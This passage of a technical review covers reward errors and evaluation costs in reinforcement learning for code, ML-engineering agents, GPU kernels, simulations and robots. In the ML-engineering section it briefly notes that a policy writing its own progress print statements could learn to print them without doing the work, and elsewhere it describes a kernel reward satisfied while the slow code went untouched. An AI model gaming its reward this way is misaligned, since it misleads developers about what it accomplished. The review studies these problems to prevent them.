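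This suggests that developers can test for the problem before training by scoring rollouts of the initial policy and comparing the average reward of each undesirable outcome with that of the rollouts it could replace. In a stacking task, Luo and colleagues used this test to predict which of three block arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two.

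They also corrected the reward without new labels by rendering the images again with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, nearly the same changes as with the simulator's own record. On a physical robot, the original reward produced wrong-drawer failures in 24.2% of trials and the corrected one in 10.8%.

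### When the machine causes the error

A correct test suite can still give wrong rewards if the computer running it is overloaded or faulty. Rewards for fast code are especially vulnerable. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) timed unchanged programs on machines that were also running the training. A program's ranking against a fixed set of human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points between runs. The original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide the result.

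Chambon and colleagues made the measurements more reliable by writing larger tests, running them on a separate cluster, and rerunning human solutions to correct for changes in the cluster's speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96. They also replaced a continuous reward for speed with a pass/fail threshold. In one comparison, this raised how often the model produced a correct program that ranked in the faster half of human solutions from 24.3% to 29.8%, probably because small timing errors no longer changed most scores.

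Two features of ordinary training make timing errors worse. The first is that GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. If seven programs score 0.50 and noise lifts the eighth to 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, as large as if it were the only correct program of the eight. Chambon and colleagues therefore leave out the division. The second is experience replay, which they avoid because stored timings reflect how busy the machines were at the time.

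With all the changes, 31.3% of the programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model placed in the faster half of the human ranking, compared with 18.0% after ordinary training for correctness. With a simple reward for speed on the original tests, the share was at most 18.9%.

Sandbox faults can affect correctness rewards as well. When training of an earlier KAT-Coder model kept crashing, Kwai's team first blamed the algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. An audit then found that about 16% of rollouts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes two main causes:

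- **Full disks.** Large software images filled the disks to about 95%, and the constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes until 6% to 7% of rollouts timed out. Deleting unneeded images earlier reduced this to below 1%.
- **Wrong settings.** Variables that the system set at start-up overrode others that the tests depended on, which corrupted the results of another 6% to 7% of samples. After a fix, the rate was below 1%.

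Overall, the error rate fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer.

An error rate of 6% or 7% can do a lot of damage in group methods. Suppose that eight patches are all correct and each has a 6.5% chance of a false failure. The probability that at least one fails is 42%, compared with 8% at an error rate of 1%. If exactly one fails, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so the policy learns to avoid a correct solution, even though all eight advantages should have been zero. False failures are also unlikely to be purely random. Timeouts probably affect large repositories and slow tests most often, so the policy could learn to avoid whatever those tasks require.

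### Reward errors that help

Some incorrect rewards speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified policy with a fixed list of possible outputs. In the simplest case, the score $\ell_y$ that determines the probability of output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward.

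Suppose a mediocre output has a probability of 30% and a true reward of 0.6, the best output has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and every other output has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.19. The mediocre output's score rises at a rate of 0.123 and the best output's at 0.008, so the policy moves towards the mediocre output first and may stay there for a long time. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of 0, its score falls slightly and the best output's score rises faster, at a rate of 0.010.

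Other errors make little difference. An incorrect reward usually doesn't make an output more likely if the reward is still below the policy's initial average. Errors on very unlikely outputs also have little influence at first, but their influence grows quickly as training gets longer. Low probability would not have limited the error in the drawer task, where 14% of the initial rollouts already opened the wrong drawer.

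The result applies to partial credit, such as the 2/3 that program C scores in the Fibonacci task under the rule that gives credit for each test passed. If the policy writes such programs much more often than correct ones, the credit may hinder its learning. Shang and colleagues found this effect in experiments with verifiable rewards. Avoiding it, as well as reducing noise, may be why stricter rewards worked well for StepFun and for Chambon and colleagues.

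KAT-Coder nevertheless gives failed attempts credit for finding the right files and passing some of the tests. The theory assumes exact gradients, so even an output with a probability of 1% has some influence. In practice, when a policy rarely succeeds, most groups contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them without partial credit. Partial credit is therefore most useful before the policy can solve a task at all, and it might be better to withdraw it once full successes appear regularly.

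These results also change how developers should test a reward model fitted to human ratings. The usual measure is how often the model ranks the better response first, which treats every mistake as equally serious. Shang and colleagues devised measures that account for how much each mistake would harm the policy in question. These usually predicted the quality of the trained model better, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

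## Which method suits which price?

The more time or money an evaluation takes, the harder it is to justify graded branches, and the more a developer gains from reusing stored rollouts or using credit signals that need no new scores. But researchers with slow or expensive graders have mostly found faster or cheaper ways to get each score instead.

### One update at three prices

Suppose a full rollout costs $g$ to generate and each evaluation costs $r$, ignoring the cost of the update. GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt then costs $8g + 8r$ per prompt. If the trainer adds four graded branches to each rollout, each half as long as a full rollout, the 32 branches add $16g$ of generation and $32r$ of grading, for a total of $24g + 40r$.

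Policy-only credit needs no new scores, but the policy has to read each response again in an extra forward pass. At an assumed cost of $0.1g$ per pass, which is close to the cost in the runs of Khandoga and colleagues, the table's total for a batch of eight is $8.8g + 8r$. With experience replay, a trainer that uses every rollout twice needs only four new rollouts per batch, which cost $4g + 4r$.

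| Method | Cost per batch of eight | r = 0.01g | r = g | r = 100g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8g + 8r | 8.08g | 16g | 808g |
| With four graded branches per rollout | 24g + 40r | 24.4g | 64g | 4,024g |
| With policy-only credit | 8.8g + 8r | 8.88g | 16.8g | 808.8g |
| With each rollout used twice | 4g + 4r | 4.04g | 8g | 404g |

Graded branches cost about 3, 4 and 5 times as much as plain GRPO at the three prices, so an update with branches must improve the policy as much as that many ordinary updates to justify its cost. Shorter branches help only when grading is cheap. If each branch were a tenth as long as a rollout, branching would cost 1.4 times as much as GRPO at the lowest price, but still 5.0 times as much at the highest. Branching in fewer places helps at every price. PROVER, which branches around a single segment, would have cost between 1.12 and 1.33 times as much as GRPO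 in one of its runs, whatever the price of an evaluation.

The extra reading for policy-only credit adds 10% to the bill at the lowest evaluation price and 0.1% at the highest. Methods that read each response several times, like that of Zhu and colleagues, cost more. Four passes would add 40% at the lowest price and 0.4% at the highest. When evaluations are very expensive, even a small improvement is worth the cost of the extra reading.

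Expensive scores also make uniform groups more wasteful. At $r = 100g$, a group in which all eight rollouts fail costs $808g$, and GRPO learns nothing from it. *Using Experience Twice* adds its correction to the GRPO advantage instead of multiplying the two:

$$A_t = A_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\,\Delta_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change in a token's log-probability when the policy is given the rubric, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Such a group can therefore still change the policy, but the evidence on probability shifts is mixed, so it is uncertain whether the change is an improvement.

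Replay that uses each rollout twice halves the cost of each training sample, but the cost of reaching a given quality falls by less than half because stored samples add less information than new ones. With the values used earlier in the formula from Arnal and colleagues, the number of new rollouts needed falls by 40%.

Real tasks cover the whole range of reward evaluation costs. In Du and colleagues' coding runs, the agent's own work took 840 of the 920 seconds in an average attempt. Set-up and tests took the other 80 seconds, so $r$ was less than $0.1g$. The judge for medical answers took about twice as long as generation and the update combined. Having a specialist read a short answer can easily cost more than $100g$.

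The table keeps the same grader throughout. At $r = 100g$, grading makes up 99% of GRPO's cost. A grader that costs a tenth as much would lower the total from $808g$ to $88g$, while using each rollout twice would lower it only to $404g$.

### Counted cost and measured time

Measured device time can rise much less than this count suggests. In the runs of Li and colleagues, tests took about 12% as long as rollouts, so the count for half-length branches would predict 3.2 times the device time of GRPO. The measured ratio was 1.71, mainly because their branches were much shorter, which alone lowers the prediction to 1.9. The update also took the same time with and without branches, so total time rose by a smaller proportion than generation and grading time did.

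Training can take less time without any change in the number of evaluations. When Du and colleagues delayed each update until every rollout in the batch had finished, the slowest rollouts added a median of 39 minutes and once more than two hours. Letting generation continue during updates shortened a training step from an estimated 1.9 hours to 1.0. A team with a deadline may prefer this to a method that halves the cost of grading but leaves the GPUs idle.

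### Code that has to train a model

A machine-learning engineering agent writes programs that train models, and its score depends on how well those models predict held-out data. Running one program can take minutes or hours. Researchers often test these agents on MLE-Bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 competitions. The model wrote a complete program without running it, so each reward evaluation included the time to run the program. Training used PPO with batches of 128 programs and took one to three days per competition on eight GPUs.

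One trainer updated the policy as results arrived, to keep the hardware busy, but this favoured fast programs. If the policy chooses a solution with probability $\pi$ and the solution takes $\Delta t$ to run, it produces about $\pi T/\Delta t$ results in a period of length $T$. If two solutions are equally likely and take 10 and 200 seconds, the faster one produces 20 times as many results. On a text-classification task, this pushed the agent towards simple logistic regressions that ran in less than a second, although slower solutions scored higher.

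Yang and colleagues corrected the imbalance by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels $\Delta t$. Waiting for every program to finish would also have worked, but they rejected it because it wastes hardware and some models train for days.

Partial credit was also meant to provide more information from each slow run. A program that failed completely scored −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it had reached, such as loading the data. A frozen copy of the model inserted the print statements that recorded these stages. If the policy being trained had written them, it could have learned to print the messages without doing the work.

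In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the programs themselves faster. In their original 60 competitions, one execution took 196 seconds on average, and the agent could take up to 20 turns per attempt. If it ran code in every turn, a group of eight attempts would need 8.7 hours of machine time. They traced the delay to the size of the datasets, which averaged about 4 million examples, so they had language models write 848 new tasks with a similar structure but only 50 to 200 examples each. An execution then took 14 seconds, and the same group would need 38 minutes.

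Most of this saving comes from generating attempts, because the agent trains its models during the attempt and scoring the final predictions is quick. According to the table, reusing stored attempts would also have saved resources, but Zhou and colleagues wanted to train only on attempts by the current policy. They also decided against shrinking the original datasets, which would have changed the test sets and made the competitions' published scores useless as thresholds.

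Training on tiny datasets seems to help with real ones, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. On 22 real competitions that the agents had not seen, the share of medal-level results rose from 13.6% to 22.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, from 18.2% to 22.7% at 14 billion, and from 13.6% to 27.3% at 30 billion. These are gains of two, one and three competitions. On a second benchmark with 62 tasks, the largest model's score relative to human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with one agent framework, but only from 26.0 to 28.7 with another.

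A developer with a fixed deadline may want fast programs after all. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, charge the agent for the time its programs take:

$$\tilde R = R - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

A program's adjusted score is $R - \hat\rho\,\delta$, where $R$ is its score, $\delta$ is its running time in seconds and $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of the reward that a good policy earns per second. Suppose one program scores 0.80 in 100 seconds and another scores 0.75 in 20. If $\hat\rho$ is 0.002, the adjusted scores are 0.60 and 0.71, so the faster program ranks higher. If $\hat\rho$ is 0.0005, they are 0.75 and 0.74, so the slower program ranks higher.

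Measuring the rate with fresh rollouts would mean running many slow programs before each update. Tian and Yang instead estimate it from stored results, which remain useful for this even though the policy does not train on the old rollouts. A program that crashes on its first line takes almost no time and would otherwise avoid the deduction for running time, so they count every failure as using the full time limit and give it a penalty of −10.

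With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method's scores at the end of the time budget were 19.2% better on average than those of ordinary reinforcement learning. This average covers 20 of 22 competitions, excluding the largest and smallest gains. Because ordinary training did not reward speed, the result supports using the method under a time limit but does not show which agent would find the best solution without one.

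### Timing GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and a trainer that rewards fast kernels has to time them. *CUDA-L1* (2025) times each candidate for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU, which allows tens of thousands to a million rounds. Each round runs the candidate and a reference program in random order, because the second run benefits from data left in fast memory. *CUDA-L1* repeats suspiciously large speed-ups on a second GPU and accepts them only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. The paper explains that timing noise destabilises training and that timings vary much more on a shared GPU, even when it seems lightly used.

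If writing a kernel takes 18 GPU-seconds, a 30-minute evaluation takes 100 times as much GPU time, or $100g$. Evaluating a group of eight then takes 4 GPU-hours, and adding four branches per rollout would raise that to 20. Replay looks more promising than branching. A stored speed-up should stay valid for longer than a stored running time because the candidate and the reference run under the same conditions.

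*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a much quicker measurement, the median of five runs. The reward depends on the logarithm of the speed-up and stops rising at a factor of 16, so a false 100-fold speed-up earns no more reward than a real 16-fold one. The cap does not protect against small timing errors. Neither project tested the other's procedure, so it is unclear how much of the 30 minutes is necessary.

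Hardware and convenience shaped the design of *Kevin* (2025), another model that writes kernels. Each of eight GPUs generates kernels for one task, moves the language model to main memory, times the kernels and then loads the model again. The team needs no separate machines for timing, but a GPU cannot time one kernel while it writes another. Full runs still took several days. The researchers stopped at 40 to 50 steps to compare more configurations. This choice, rather than a calculation of the best method, limited the number of evaluations.

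Longer timing cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) gives an example in which the model's kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the program's running time on the GPU, so it had left the slow parts untouched. In a better solution, the model's kernels accounted for 86%. *Dr. Kernel* adds this share to the reward and filters out many kernels whose share is small. Like discarding uniform groups, this filter saves no evaluations.

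### Simulations and laboratory experiments

When scores come from a slow scientific calculation, a network can predict most of them, and the calculation can be used to check a few. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to reduce the drag on an aircraft wing by adjusting 30 settings for blowing and suction along its surface. Each airflow simulation took two to three minutes, and adding more processors no longer made it faster.

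Training ran for 300,000 episodes of 30 steps, so it needed about 9 million scores. The simulations would have taken 43 years if run one after another at two and a half minutes each. Eberhard and colleagues ran about 3,000 simulations, which would take five days, and trained a reward network on the results. Every 10,000 episodes, they retrained the network with true scores for some designs the agent had recently reached. Without these updates, the agent improved only slightly on the starting design.

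The reported 3,000-fold speed-up compares the method with a run that would simulate every step, which nobody would attempt. In a second task, the agent improved molecules by making at most five changes to each. The true score came from a quantum-chemistry calculation, and about 4,000 calculations supported 25,000 predictions, or only about six predictions per calculation. Retraining the network made no difference there, probably because the agent stayed close to the molecules in the original data. The trainer must also be able to score every intermediate state, so the method does not carry over directly to tasks with a single score at the end.

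Laboratory experiments would add longer waits. If each experiment took a day, running 3,000 in sequence would take more than eight years, while testing 96 samples at once would reduce that to about a month. The number of rounds would then matter more than the number of evaluations, as with slow human ratings.

### Robots

With a physical robot, both rollouts and evaluations are expensive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour, explains why. Every attempt takes real time, and cameras and sensors may not show clearly whether the robot succeeded. The judgment may also have to come before the attempt ends, because one wrong movement can damage the hardware. The review finds that methods generally become less trustworthy as they become cheaper and quicker to use. A person's verdict is closest to what the task requires, while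 a policy's own uncertainty costs almost nothing to use but is only indirectly related to success.

Replay is more practical than branching from the middle of an attempt, which would require someone to put the robot arm and every object back in place. Replay requires no further movement. Wan and colleagues describe two systems that use it. HIL-SERL keeps demonstrations and an operator's corrections in its replay buffer, and its robots learned within a few hours to succeed almost every time at precise tasks. PEBBLE learns its reward from human preferences and rescores the stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

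Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, studied which recordings of failures are worth collecting for a learned reward. They adapted Robometer, the reward model from the drawer experiment, with failures from four sources:

- **Kinesthetic teaching:** an operator guides the arm through a failure by hand, resets the objects and replays the movement on camera. This is the most expensive source.
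- **Policy rollouts:** the robot attempts the task with its existing policy, which takes about half as much collection work.
- **Human video:** a person acts out the failures by hand, without a robot.
- **Simulation:** after someone has built a virtual copy of the scene, software generates and labels failures at almost no extra cost.

They then used each version of the reward model to train a robot to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups. A person still recorded whether each episode succeeded, and the reward combined this judgment with Robometer's estimate of progress. The adapted models therefore made the reward more informative but did not replace human evaluation.

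The training method reuses data heavily. It leaves the robot's large pretrained policy unchanged and trains a small network that steers it. For each new transition, it takes 10 training steps, each on a batch of 64 stored transitions, for a total of 640. The language-model experiments described earlier trained on at most three rollouts per new evaluation. The difference fits the replay formula, since new robot data are hard to collect and updates to a small network take little compute.

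Averaged over the three tasks, the trained robot succeeded in 40% of trials with the unadapted Robometer and in 60% to 73.3% with the adapted versions. The highest figure came from kinesthetic teaching, which is not a cheap source. Each average comes from 60 trials, so chance could explain the difference between the lowest adapted result (36 successes) and the highest (44). The improvement over the unadapted model's 24 successes is clearer.

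The 40% baseline is low partly because of a single failure. In the stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, so the unadapted model estimated progress at about 50% before the robot had moved a cup. Training with this reward lowered the success rate from 45% to 5%. If stacking had stayed at 45%, the baseline would have been 53%.

Large amounts of cheap data did not make up for its lower quality. On recorded test episodes, the reward model improved with up to about ten policy rollouts or simulated failures per task, but with 20 policy rollouts per task it did worse than without any adaptation. Larger datasets also meant longer training, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra data or the longer training caused the decline.

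These tests on recordings only weakly predicted results on the robot. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the better of two accuracy measures correlated at only 0.40 with the success rate after training, and this could be due to chance. The measures did expose the faulty stacking reward, but a developer choosing between rewards that all look reasonable would still have to train and test the robot with each one.
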